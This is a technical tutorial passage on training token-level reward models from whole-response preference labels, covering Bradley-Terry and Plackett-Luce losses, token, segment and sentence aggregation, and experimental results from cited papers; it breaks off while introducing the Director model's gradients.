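# Training token-level reward models from preference labels

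## What a token-level reward model is and what a preference label tells it

A reward model is a neural network that scores text, and developers use its scores to train or steer a language model toward responses that people prefer. Most reward models give a single score to a complete response. A token-level reward model scores every token, the word or piece of a word that a language model reads and writes as one unit. People compare whole responses and rarely mark individual tokens, so the model has to learn token scores from these comparisons.

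A language model writes one token at a time. Its input at each step is the prefix, which is the prompt plus the response so far. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into two parts. A network turns the prefix into a hidden representation, a list of $D$ numbers. An unembedding matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, then turns the hidden representation into one unnormalised score, or logit, per token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

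A reward model is usually the same network with a different last layer. In place of the unembedding matrix sits a reward head, in the simplest case a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ that map the hidden representation $\mathbf{h}$ of prompt $x$ and response $y$ to one number:

$$r(x,y)=\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}(x,y)+b$$

### From preferences to a trained policy

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard pipeline in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model (the "policy") so that its responses score highly. Each preference record holds a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating these records as ground truth, because two reasonable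 annotators may disagree, and a labeller may reward length or a confident tone in a wrong answer.

A policy that chases the score alone can drift into strange text that happens to fool the reward model. Trainers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and penalise the policy for moving away from it. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the quantity to maximise as

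$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the KL divergence is the average log ratio between the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the policy's own responses. In practice trainers charge the penalty token by token. If the policy has raised a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.75, the log ratio is 0.41, and with $\beta=0.1$ that token costs 0.04. So the ordinary recipe already contains a token-level term. It is the preference part of the reward that arrives in one lump, at the end.

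### The Bradley-Terry loss

Suppose the prompt is "What is 2+3?" and the label records that "It is 5" is better than "It is 6". An untrained reward model scores the first at 0.7 and the second at 0.9, which is the wrong way round. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the preferred response $y_w$ beats the rejected response $y_l$:

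$$p=\sigma(r_w-r_l)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}}$$

Here $p=\sigma(-0.2)=0.45$. The loss is $L=-\log p$, about 0.80, and training lowers it. Its gradient with respect to the two scores is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_w}=-(1-p),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_l}=1-p$$

Gradient descent pushes the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down with equal strength. The strength is the prediction error, $1-p$, which is 0.55 in the example. If a step of size 0.1 acted directly on the scores, they would go to 0.755 and 0.845, and the probability would rise to 0.48. In a real model, the step changes the weights, which then change the scores. Once the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, the error is near zero and the pair has little further effect on training.

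The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both scores changes neither. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and concludes that nobody should read a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

For the weight vector in the head, the gradient is $-(1-p)(\mathbf{h}_w-\mathbf{h}_l)$, so its size depends on both the prediction error and the distance between the two hidden representations. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the dependence on distance causes problems. Among pairs with nearly equal prediction error, the size of the gradient still rose steadily with the distance. On RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled pairs, the reasoning pairs lay closest together and produced the weakest gradients. Weighting each pair by the inverse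 of its distance improved accuracy on those pairs by more than 5% in some settings. This matters for token scores because a pair that differs in one decisive token, such as "It is 5" and "It is 6", is likely to be a close pair, and the ordinary loss produces the weakest gradients for close pairs.

### Why the loss touches only the last token

Language models usually read from left to right, so the hidden representation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The label applies to the complete response, and only the representation at the last position can depend on all of it. The usual code, as Lambert gives it, therefore takes the representation at the last real token and passes only that vector through the head.

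The head can also produce scores at earlier positions, but the loss doesn't include those scores, so they aren't trained to mean anything. The earlier hidden representations do receive some training, because the last position draws on them. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) measured the result on seven base models. At the last token, ordinary reward models picked the preferred response 84 to 94% of the time. Halfway through the two responses, they did so only 48 to 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Reward models that Nikulkov trained to score partial responses reached 88.9% on the same test, so the low accuracy isn't simply due to half a response holding too little information.

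### What token scores are for

Researchers most often mention reinforcement learning as a use for token-level reward models. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning multiplies the adjustment for each token by the reward for the whole response, so when the policy wrongly answers "It is 6", the harmless "It" is penalized as much as the "6". Working out which tokens raised or lowered the reward is called the credit assignment problem.

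The field has standard quantities for this. Suppose the final reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that after "It is" the policy writes "5" three-quarters of the time and "6" the rest of the time.

- The value of a prefix is the expected final reward from there, so the value of "It is" is 0.75.
- The Q-value is the same expectation after a given next token: 1 for "5" and 0 for "6".
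- The advantage is the Q-value minus the value, which gives "5" an advantage of 0.25 and "6" one of −0.75.

All of these values depend on the policy. A policy that was better at arithmetic would give the same prefix a higher value. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a method called VinePPO, which estimates a prefix's value by sampling several continuations and averaging their rewards. With eight samples at each position, a 500-token response requires 4,000 extra continuations. It is more common to train a separate value network alongside the policy.

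That value network is also the best reason to doubt that reinforcement learning needs token-level rewards. Xiao and Zhu (2026) argue in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that a reward given only at the end works well because training never uses it in that raw form, but through advantages that already carry it back to every token. They add that the quality of a word choice often shows only in the context of the whole text, so a score for the whole text may be sparse but accurate. Nikulkov, who wants token-level scores, concedes that true token-level rewards may be too noisy and suggests pooling them over sentences or steps.

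Token-level rewards are needed even more in guided decoding, because there is no training run to spread a response-level reward across tokens. The language model stays frozen, and at each step the system adds a weighted reward score to the logit of each candidate token before choosing one. A score that exists only for finished responses can't guide that choice. *MT-RewardTree* (Feng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses token rewards this way to steer machine translation without further training the translator.

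People also want token-level scores so they can find errors in a response. Nikulkov used a prompt asking for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and scored a response that had 10 in place of 8. An ordinary reward model's running score fluctuated throughout the response. The running score of a model trained on partial responses dropped sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovered as later numbers were correct.

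Some researchers have collected direct labels, such as feedback on single sentences, but *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026) describes a larger body of work that infers token rewards from preferences between whole responses.

### The forms a label can take

The most common preference label records which of two responses is better, and the Bradley-Terry loss applies to it directly. Whoever builds the data decides how much the two responses have in common. Feng and colleagues made pairs of translations that share a prefix and diverge at one token. They took the two most likely next tokens, sampled three full translations from each, scored those with an automatic quality metric and recorded which token led to better results. A model trained on these pairs picked the better next token 66.0% of the time. A model trained on ordinary pairs of translations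 did so 57.4% of the time, not far above chance.

Labellers may instead rank several responses. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, they ranked between four and nine per prompt. One way to train on a ranking is to split it into all its pairs, which gives 36 pairs for nine responses. Lambert notes that these pairs overlap so heavily that spreading them through the dataset causes overfitting, and that keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch fixes this. The other way is to use the Plackett-Luce loss. It takes a softmax of the scores over the whole list to get the top response's probability, removes that response, does the same for the runner-up among those left, and so on. With two responses, this is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss.

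A pass or fail label applies to a single response, so training doesn't require pairs. Each response is labelled 1 or 0, and the loss is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. In an outcome reward model, trainers copy the label onto every token of the response, and the model learns to predict after each token whether the final answer will be right. If "It is" begins one response labelled 1 and another labelled 0, the prediction that minimises the loss for that prefix is 0.5, the share of its continuations in the data that succeed. This share is an estimate of the prefix's value. The label depends only on the final answer, so the tokens in a bad reasoning step still get the target 1 if the answer happens to be right.

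Grades, such as marks out of five, can enter in several ways:

- The model can predict each grade by regression, with a squared-error loss. Xiao and Zhu point out that this suffers when raters use the scale differently.
- The difference in grades can become a margin $m$ inside the Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l-m)$, as in Meta's Llama 2. With grades of 5 and 2 the margin is 3, and the error in the running example goes from 0.55 to 0.96.
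- The grades can set a weight on the loss. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives a version with weights of 1, 3 or 10, depending on how far apart the two responses are in quality. A weight of 3 turns the push of 0.55 into 1.65.

None of these has become standard practice, and Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing its benefit shrink with scale.

Finally, the label can be a probability. A language model acting as judge may put 80% on "It is 5", or four labellers out of five may choose it. Call this soft target $q$. The loss becomes

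$$L=-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

and its gradient with respect to the score difference $r_w-r_l$ comes out as $p-q$. An ordinary hard label is the case $q=1$, which gives back $-(1-p)$. With $q=0.8$ the gradient in the example is $0.45-0.8=-0.35$, so the push is weaker. The more important change is where it stops. A hard label goes on pulling the two scores apart for ever, if ever more faintly, while a soft label of 0.8 is content with a gap of 1.39 and pushes back beyond it. Label smoothing is the blunt version, with the same $q$ a little under 1 for every pair, as insurance against wrong labels.

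### Three kinds of head

To score tokens, the reward model needs an output for each of them, and the methods in the following sections use three designs.

- A scalar head is the weight vector from above, run after every token instead of only the last. It reads the "5" first and then scores the text that ends there. To compare candidate next tokens it has to read each in turn, which makes guided decoding slow.
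- A head with one free score per vocabulary token has the shape of the unembedding matrix. After "It is" it gives a score to "5", to "6" and to every other token at once, before any of them is on the page. The scores are free in the sense that each can rise without forcing another to fall.
- A head with one normalised probability per vocabulary token adds the softmax, and the reward is then a log probability, or its change from the reference model. More probability for "5" necessarily means less for something else.

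With any of these, the simplest way to connect token scores to a preference label is to add up each response's token scores and use the totals as the response scores in the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose the scores for "It", "is" and "5" are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, and those for "It", "is" and "6" are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6. The totals are 0.7 and 0.9, as before, so the model still gives the label a probability of 0.45 and the prediction error is still 0.55. The first two tokens have the same scores in both responses because their prefixes are the same, so the whole mistake is in the last token. The label doesn't indicate where the mistake is, and many other sets of token scores would give the same totals.

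## Adding up a separate score for each token

The idea of fitting step-by-step scores to comparisons of whole runs comes from imitation learning, which trains robots and other agents from examples of behaviour. Researchers in that field scored each step of a run and adjusted the scores until the better of two runs had the higher total. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to tokens. Its reward model is a small language model whose reward head outputs a number between 0 and 1 at each position. An aggregation rule combines these numbers into one score for the response, and training fits these scores to a ranking of complete responses.

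### The push that reaches each token

Write $r_t$ for the score of token $t$ and $e$ for the evaluation of a response of $T$ tokens. If the aggregation rule is a sum, the evaluation and the loss for a labelled pair are

$$e=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,\qquad L=-\log\frac{\exp(e_w)}{\exp(e_w)+\exp(e_l)}=-\log\sigma(e_w-e_l)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with totals in place of single scores. Yang and colleagues usually trained on more than two responses at a time, five in one task and three in another, and for those they used the Plackett-Luce loss. With $K$ responses numbered from best to worst, the loss and its gradient with respect to the $j$-th evaluation are

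$$L=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{\exp(e_k)}{\sum_{i=k}^{K}\exp(e_i)},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_j}=-1+\sum_{k=1}^{j}\frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_{i=k}^{K}\exp(e_i)}$$

For three responses that start with equal evaluations, the gradients from best to worst are −0.67, −0.17 and 0.83. Gradient descent therefore raises the evaluation of the best response, slightly raises that of the middle one and lowers that of the worst. With two responses, the formula reduces to $-(1-p)$ and $1-p$.

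The gradient for a token is the gradient for its response multiplied by $\partial e/\partial r_t$. Under a sum, that derivative is 1 for every token, so for a pair

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_t}=-(1-p)\ \text{ in the preferred response},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_t}=1-p\ \text{ in the rejected response}$$

Training pushes the scores of all tokens in the preferred response up equally and those of all tokens in the rejected response down equally. The strength of the push depends only on the prediction error for the pair.

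In the running example, the totals are 0.7 for "It is 5" and 0.9 for "It is 6", and the prediction error is 0.55. A step of size 0.1 acting directly on the scores has this effect:

| Token | Score | Gradient from "It is 5" | Gradient from "It is 6" | Net gradient | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.2 | −0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.2 |
| is | 0.1 | −0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.4 | −0.55 | none | −0.55 | 0.455 |
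| 6 | 0.6 | none | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.545 |

"It" and "is" each have the same prefix in both responses, so each gets the same score in both. Training raises that score for the preferred response and lowers it equally for the other, so the two changes cancel. Only the scores of tokens where the responses differ change, and in this pair those are the right scores to change.

In most pairs the cancellation is incomplete, because it is exact only up to the first difference. If the responses were "It is 5, of course" and "It is 6, of course", the words "of course" would follow different prefixes and have separate scores in each response. The loss would push up "of course" after "5" exactly as hard as it pushed up "5", and a single pair has no information about which of them made the response better.

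The network can learn to score tokens differently only through its parameters, which all the training examples share. Suppose the prediction error is 0.55 on every pair. A phrase that turns up equally often in preferred and rejected responses gets an average push of zero. A correct sum that appears in the preferred response nine times out of ten gets an average upward push of $0.9\times0.55-0.1\times0.55=0.44$. The network can learn different scores for the two as long as its hidden representations distinguish them. But if good responses tend to open with a certain polite phrase, the same averaging gives that phrase a high score, whether or not any annotator cared about it. In general, many different ways of dividing a response's score among its tokens fit the same labels.

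### One update to a scalar head

A tiny scalar head shows the sharing at work. Suppose each hidden representation $\mathbf{h}_t$ has two numbers, and the head has weights $\mathbf{w}=(0.4,\,0.2)$ and constant $b=0$. Let the representations be $(0.5,0)$ at "It", $(0,0.5)$ at "is", $(1,0)$ at "5" and $(1,1)$ at "6". These give the scores 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. The gradient for the weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{w}}=-(1-p)\Big(\sum_{t\in y_w}\mathbf{h}_t-\sum_{t\in y_l}\mathbf{h}_t\Big)$$

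The shared opening cancels in the difference, which leaves $(1,0)-(1,1)=(0,-1)$. The gradient is then $(0,\,0.55)$, so a step of size 0.1 changes the weights to $(0.4,\,0.145)$.

With the new weights, the score of "6" falls to 0.545, as in the table, but the score of "5" stays at 0.4 because the weight it relies on didn't change. The score of "is" falls from 0.1 to 0.07, even though its pushes cancelled, because its representation overlaps with that of "6". The probability of the label rises from 0.45 to 0.46. So a token's score after training depends on the labels and on which other tokens the network represents similarly.

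Limiting the range of the scores also affects how much they change in training. If a logistic function squeezes the head's raw output into the range from 0 to 1, the gradient for the raw output gains a factor of $r_t(1-r_t)$, which is 0.24 for a score of 0.4 but only 0.09 for a score of 0.1. Scores already near 0 or 1 therefore change less, regardless of which response was preferred.

The constant $b$ cancels out of the loss in a response-level model, but it can affect the loss when unsqueezed token scores are summed. The sum includes $b$ once per token, so the gradient of the loss with respect to $b$ is $-(1-p)(T_w-T_l)$, where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses. If annotators tend to prefer longer responses, training raises $b$, and every extra token then adds a little to the total score.

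### Length bias and the alternatives to a sum

When token scores lie between 0 and 1, longer responses tend to get higher totals even before training. Yang and colleagues give the example of a 5-token response and a 15-token response whose tokens all score 1, so the totals are 5 and 15. If the shorter response is the preferred one, the model gives that label a probability of $\sigma(-10)$, about 0.00005, and training has to undo a gap that comes only from length. Summing suited imitation learning for robots, where the task was often to stay upright or keep walking for as long as possible, but length alone doesn't make a summary better.

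Their main alternative is the average, multiplied by the mean length $C$ of the responses being compared:

$$e^{\text{avg}}=\frac{C}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

In the example, $C$ is 10, and both evaluations come to 10. Multiplying by $C$ keeps the numbers on the same scale as a sum, so a developer can switch rules without retuning everything else.

Averaging also changes the gradient. Each token's push is now $C/T$ times the push on the response, where $C/T$ is 2 for the short response and 0.67 for the long one. Tokens within a response still get equal pushes, but the score of a token in the short response moves three times as far as the score of a token in the long one. As a result, the pushes on a shared opening no longer cancel. If the two responses began with the same words, those words would get a net push of $1.33\,(1-p)$, upward if the label prefers the short response and downward if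 it prefers the long one. The average removes the length bias from the evaluations but adds some noise to the scores of shared tokens.

The other two rules let tokens count unequally. The soft maximum is

$$e^{\max}=C\beta\log\sum_{t=1}^{T}\exp(r_t/\beta),\qquad \frac{\partial e^{\max}}{\partial r_t}=C\,\frac{\exp(r_t/\beta)}{\sum_{s}\exp(r_s/\beta)}$$

where $\beta$ is here a temperature, unrelated to the penalty strength in reinforcement learning. A high-scoring token gets more of the push, and a low temperature makes the split more uneven. The soft minimum puts $-\beta$ in place of $\beta$, which gives more of the push to low-scoring tokens. For "It is 5", with scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, the tokens share the push as follows:

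| Aggregation rule | It | is | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum or average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Soft maximum, $\beta=2$ | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Soft maximum, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Soft minimum, $\beta=2$ | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Soft minimum, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Yang and colleagues proposed the soft maximum for texts in which one key token matters more than several mediocre ones. But they ran their main experiments at a temperature of $\beta=2$. With scores between 0 and 1, no token's share of the gradient can then be more than $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, times another's, so the soft maximum splits the gradient almost as evenly as an average does.

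They also present both soft rules as remedies for length bias, but both rules are themselves biased by length. Each added token increases the sum inside the logarithm, so it always raises the soft maximum. The soft maximum is 42 for the 5-token response and 64 for the 15-token response, a wider gap than the one between their sums. At $\beta=2$, a response more than 1.65 times as long as another gets the higher evaluation even if all its tokens score 0 and all the other's score 1. The soft minimum is equally biased toward short responses.

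### The experiments of 2023

Yang and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with models that were small even for the time. In both tasks, an automatic metric ranked the sampled texts, so the reward model was trained without human preferences.

In one task, the policy wrote a five-token prompt, and a second, frozen language model used the prompt to classify texts by filling in a missing word. The policy learned from 16 examples of each class. Training multiplied the adjustment for each token by that token's own score, so a token got no credit for anything that came after it. RLPrompt, an earlier method, gives a reward only when the prompt is complete. On SST-2, a set of film reviews labeled positive or negative, the new prompts reached 92.6% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for RLPrompt. On a four-way news classification task, the figures were 82.8% and 79.7%. The standard deviations were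 mostly between one and two points, so the SST-2 result on its own is weak evidence that the new method is better.

All the prompts had the same length, so summing the token scores was equivalent to averaging them. The soft maximum did slightly better than either on news and on restaurant and shop reviews, but worse on SST-2. The prompts that worked well on news often contained a word such as "Tags" or "Category", which fits the idea that a single token can account for most of a prompt's performance.

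The method's lead over RLPrompt grew on longer prompts, to 10 points at ten tokens and 16 points at twenty, as one would expect if a single late reward becomes harder to learn from as the text grows. This evidence is weaker because Yang and colleagues used RLPrompt's default settings, which may not suit long prompts, and because their own method also got worse with length, dropping to 80.9% at twenty tokens. Its longer prompts mostly contained many repeated tokens, and one 20-token example used "Movie" and "Video" seven times each.

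The other task was to summarize news articles. Here the policy learned by imitating reference summaries, and the token scores set how much each token of the reference counted:

$$\text{weight of token } t=\frac{r_t}{\sum_{s} r_s}$$

If the three tokens of a reference scored 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the last would get 70% of the weight. The results below are ROUGE-1 scores on two standard collections of news articles. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with the reference.

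| Training method | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation, all tokens equal | 38.88 | 31.79 |
| Token weights, average | 40.94 | 33.62 |
| Token weights, soft minimum | 40.78 | 33.57 |
| Token weights, sum | 40.70 | 33.27 |
| Token weights, soft maximum | 39.98 | 32.50 |

The average beat the sum on both collections. The difference was only a few tenths of a point, but the results varied by less than a tenth from run to run. Yang and colleagues say the soft maximum did poorly because a few keywords can't make a good summary. The soft maximum's bias toward length is another possible explanation, since summaries vary in length and the prompts didn't. But length can't fully explain the result, because the soft minimum is just as biased in the other direction and did almost as well as the average.

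In the most relevant comparison, one learned score per response replaced the token scores. The average of three ROUGE scores fell from 32.63 to 31.69 on CNN/DailyMail and from 23.71 to 22.55 on XSum. The response-level version was then only slightly ahead of the best baselines, which were copying the article's first three sentences on CNN/DailyMail (31.3) and ordinary imitation on XSum (22.06). With a larger policy, the average fell from 34.42 to 33.14. Most of the lead over the best baselines therefore depended on the token scores. However, the response-level version also had to omit the division by the total, so the two versions differ in more than the unit of reward.

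Twenty people also rated summaries of 100 articles on a five-point scale, without knowing which method had produced each summary. The summaries from token weights averaged 3.61, those from the best baseline 3.29, and the reference summaries 3.88.

### Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

In these experiments, the reward model was first trained on texts from the policy, which started out writing badly. As the policy improved, its texts became unlike the reward model's training data, and the scores became less reliable. Yang and colleagues therefore periodically sampled new texts from the current policy, ranked them and continued training the reward model on the new rankings. In the prompt task they did this every 1,000 steps for the first 6,000 of 12,000 steps. Ending the reward model updates halfway reduced computation by 25 to 30% with little loss of quality.

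Retraining helped more when the first texts were worse. In the prompt task, where the untrained policy was close to useless, it raised accuracy and made the results steadier. In summarization, it added about 0.1 points of average ROUGE. The procedure took little effort because an automatic metric could rank the new texts. With human annotators, every round would require new comparisons.

### Whether a token is too small a unit

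The method also worked on much larger models. In January 2025 Yang and colleagues added results for policies with 8 billion parameters, trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. They used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges how often the policy's answers beat those of a reference model. For policies that started from Llama-3.1 Instruct, token rewards gave a win rate of 45.81%, against 40.77% for response-level rewards, after correcting for the judge's bias toward long answers. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests, the win rates were 49.3% and 36.6%.

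These figures come from *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up in which much of the same group argues that tokens are the wrong unit. A token is often a fragment of a word, and a model that reads from left to right has to score the fragment before seeing the rest. The paper shows examples of the result. In an answer about Buddhism, the group's token-level model gave high scores to some letters of "meditation" but not to others. In an answer that repeated its last sentence several times, it gave high scores to tokens in the repetitions.

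One method scores segments, which are short, coherent stretches of text. To find the boundaries, it runs a language model over the response and measures the model's uncertainty about each next token as the entropy $-\sum_v \pi_v\log \pi_v$ over the vocabulary, where $\pi_v$ is the probability of token $v$. The start of a new phrase is harder to predict than the rest of a familiar one, so a new segment begins wherever the entropy exceeds a cutoff of 1.75. With natural logarithms, this is the entropy of an even choice among about six tokens. The reward model gives each segment one score, averages the scores over the response, and is trained on ordinary preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

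The running example shows a drawback of cutting this way. After "It is", the policy samples "5" three-quarters of the time and "6" otherwise. The entropy is 0.56, far below the cutoff, so the number stays in the same segment as the words before it. The model can still score the segment "It is 6" below "It is 5", but it can't assign the lower score to the "6" alone.

Before PPO, trainers usually normalise rewards by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. A single mean and standard deviation are enough when each response has one reward, but segment scores have a different mean and spread at the start of a response than at the end. Yin and colleagues therefore use linear regression to estimate both from the segment's relative position. Suppose scores near the start average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and scores near the end average 0.9 with a standard deviation of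 0.3. A raw score of 0.3 near the start then becomes +1, while a raw score of 0.6 near the end becomes −1.

The second step spreads each segment's reward evenly over its tokens, so each token in a three-token segment with a reward of −0.6 gets −0.2. In "It is 6", the harmless "It" again gets part of the negative reward, but now only from its own segment.

Yin and colleagues trained reward models for complete responses, tokens and segments on the same public preference data, and used each to train the same policies. The results for Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, starting from a version trained only by imitation, were:

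| Unit of reward | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 16.31 | 10.4 | 6.82 |
| Response | 21.20 | 18.7 | 7.11 |
| Token | 23.84 | 26.0 | 7.13 |
| Segment | 25.11 | 30.4 | 7.15 |

Segment-level rewards score highest on all three benchmarks, but moving from responses to tokens adds more than moving from tokens to segments. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so sampling error alone is around 1.5 points for a win rate near 25%, and the 1.27-point gap between tokens and segments could be chance. The gap on Arena-Hard is more convincing. On MT-Bench, which has 80 conversations, the three kinds of reward are indistinguishable. The published comparison has no segment result for Llama-3.1 Instruct, where the token results were strongest.

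The objection to token rewards has more support on a smaller model, Phi-3-mini with 3.8 billion parameters. On Arena-Hard, token rewards scored 27.2%, below both response-level rewards at 31.3% and segment rewards at 34.0%. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rates were 27.05% for response-level rewards, 27.82% for token rewards and 31.05% for segment rewards.

Two hybrid experiments on the same model help show where the gain came from. When Yin and colleagues used the response-level reward model to score segments, the AlpacaEval rate fell to 14.39%, below the untrained policy's 18.89%. This agrees with Nikulkov's finding that ordinary reward models do little better than chance on half-finished responses. When they instead used the segment model to give one reward per response, the rate was 27.15%, practically the same as with an ordinary reward model. So the segment model was no better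 at scoring complete responses, and its advantage came from giving rewards throughout the response.

That advantage also depended heavily on the normalisation. The segment method scored 17.34% on AlpacaEval with one mean and one standard deviation for all segments, and 19.64% with no normalisation. The choice of normaliser made a difference of more than 11 points, compared with about 3 for the choice between tokens and segments. The way the reward was spread within a segment also mattered, since giving the full reward to the last token led to long answers and repeating it on every token led to short ones. The results make a fairly good case for the complete segment recipe over response-level rewards, but the size of the unit is only one part of that recipe.

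### Sentences as the unit

Segments are usually short phrases. A sentence-level reward model from 2025 uses a larger unit. It reads the scalar head's output $v_k$ at the end of each sentence and takes the change since the previous sentence, $v_k-v_{k-1}$, as that sentence's score. An attention mechanism, which is a small learned component that gives each sentence a weight $a_k$, then combines the scores into an evaluation for the Bradley-Terry loss:

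$$e=\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\,(v_k-v_{k-1})$$

The weights are essential because if they were all 1, the intermediate terms would cancel and the evaluation would be $v_K-v_0$. The starting value $v_0$ depends only on the prompt and is the same for both responses, so this would be a response-level reward model again, with no training for the earlier outputs. With unequal weights, training pushes the output at the end of sentence $k$ in proportion to $a_k-a_{k+1}$. Suppose the outputs at three sentence ends are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.7, starting from 0. The sentence scores are then 0.3, −0.2 and 0.6. Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give an evaluation of 0.3, while weights of 1 would give 0.7.

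This model beat a response-level reward model by an average of 2.7% on RewardBench, and policies trained with it outperformed all the baselines on AlpacaEval. Sentence rewards did less well in Yin and colleagues' Phi-3-mini experiments. They scored only 25.56% on AlpacaEval after a correction for the judge's bias toward longer answers, which was below response-level rewards, and they produced the longest answers of any method. But this sentence baseline lacked the score differences and attention weights, and it also split text at commas and colons, so the two results don't directly conflict.

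In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and divide its output during policy training, first among sentences and then among tokens. They argue that preference labels are noisy and apply to complete responses, so splitting the reward too finely magnifies the noise.

To measure a sentence's influence, they replace it with several alternatives and record how the reward for the response changes. A regression of these changes on the changes in the sentence's internal representation gives an influence vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ for sentence $i$. The shares come from a rule based on Nash bargaining, a formula from game theory for dividing a gain among several parties. The rule looks for positive coefficients $\beta_i$ that satisfy

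$$\beta_i u_i=1,\qquad u_i=\sum_j (\mathbf{v}_i^\top\mathbf{v}_j)\,\beta_j$$

and gives sentence $i$ the fraction $u_i/\sum_j u_j$ of the reward. If two sentences have perpendicular influence vectors of lengths 2 and 1, the solution is $\beta=(0.5,\,1)$ and $u=(2,\,1)$. The first sentence gets two-thirds of the reward and the second gets one-third.

Within a sentence, a small network gives every token a positive number $\alpha_t$, and the token's share of the sentence's reward is $\alpha_t/\sum_s\alpha_s$. If "It is 5" has a reward of 0.6 and the numbers are 1, 1 and 4, the tokens get 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Chen and colleagues train this network together with the policy, so preference labels affect it only through the fixed reward model. Its training signal is questionable because the objective, as they write it, multiplies each token's share by the log probability that the policy gives the token.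 When a response has a positive advantage, the network can improve the objective by moving credit to tokens that the policy already gives high probability, whether or not they helped.

The method is also limited because all the shares are positive, so every sentence and token gets a reward with the same sign as the response's. A false sentence in a good answer still gets a positive reward, though perhaps a small one. Training on the labels can at least make Yang and colleagues' scores high for one token and close to zero for the next, and the score differences in the 2025 sentence model can be negative.

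The experiments used a policy with 9 billion parameters. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the full method won 53% of comparisons against ordinary response-level training and lost 36.5%. It also beat a version that split the reward only among sentences, by 54.5% to 35.4%. Its margin was much smaller, about 49% to 42%, against a version that weighted tokens but treated all sentences alike. The token weights therefore seem to have contributed more to the quality of the final policy than the sentence shares did.

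The evidence for scoring sentences is that, at high learning rates, the token-only version was more likely than the sentence-only version to become unstable early in training. Chen and colleagues also report collapse at high learning rates in other methods that split rewards among tokens. At ordinary settings, however, the token-only version ended with a higher reward than the sentence-only version.

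## Scoring every possible next token and training only the one that occurred

In guided decoding, a reward model with a scalar head needs a separate pass for each candidate token. Scoring 20 candidates takes 20 passes for every token written, and scoring a whole vocabulary takes tens of thousands. Training doesn't need these extra passes, because the text already exists and one pass scores every position in it.

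A reward head with one output per vocabulary token can score every possible next token in a single pass during decoding, but it is harder to train. Only one token occurs at each position in a labelled text, so the label gives a target for that token's output and none for the tens of thousands of others.

### Director: two heads on one network

*DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) used such a head to keep language models from writing toxic, contradictory or repetitive text. Its model, Director, has two heads on top of one network. One is the usual language-model head with a softmax, and the other is a classifier head of the same shape with a logistic function on each output. For each candidate token, the classifier head separately estimates the probability that the text is acceptable if that token comes next, so these probabilities don't have to add up to 1.

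Write $\mathbf{h}$ for the hidden representation of the prefix and $\mathbf{u}_v$ for the classifier head's row for token $v$. The output for that token is $q_v=\sigma(\mathbf{u}_v^\top\mathbf{h})$. If the realised token is $y$ and the label $c$ is 1 for acceptable text and 0 for unacceptable text, the loss at that position is binary cross-entropy:

$$L=-c\log q_y-(1-c)\log(1-q_y)$$

Only $q_y$ appears in it. With $o_v=\mathbf{u}_v^\top\mathbf{h}$ for the raw output, the gradients are

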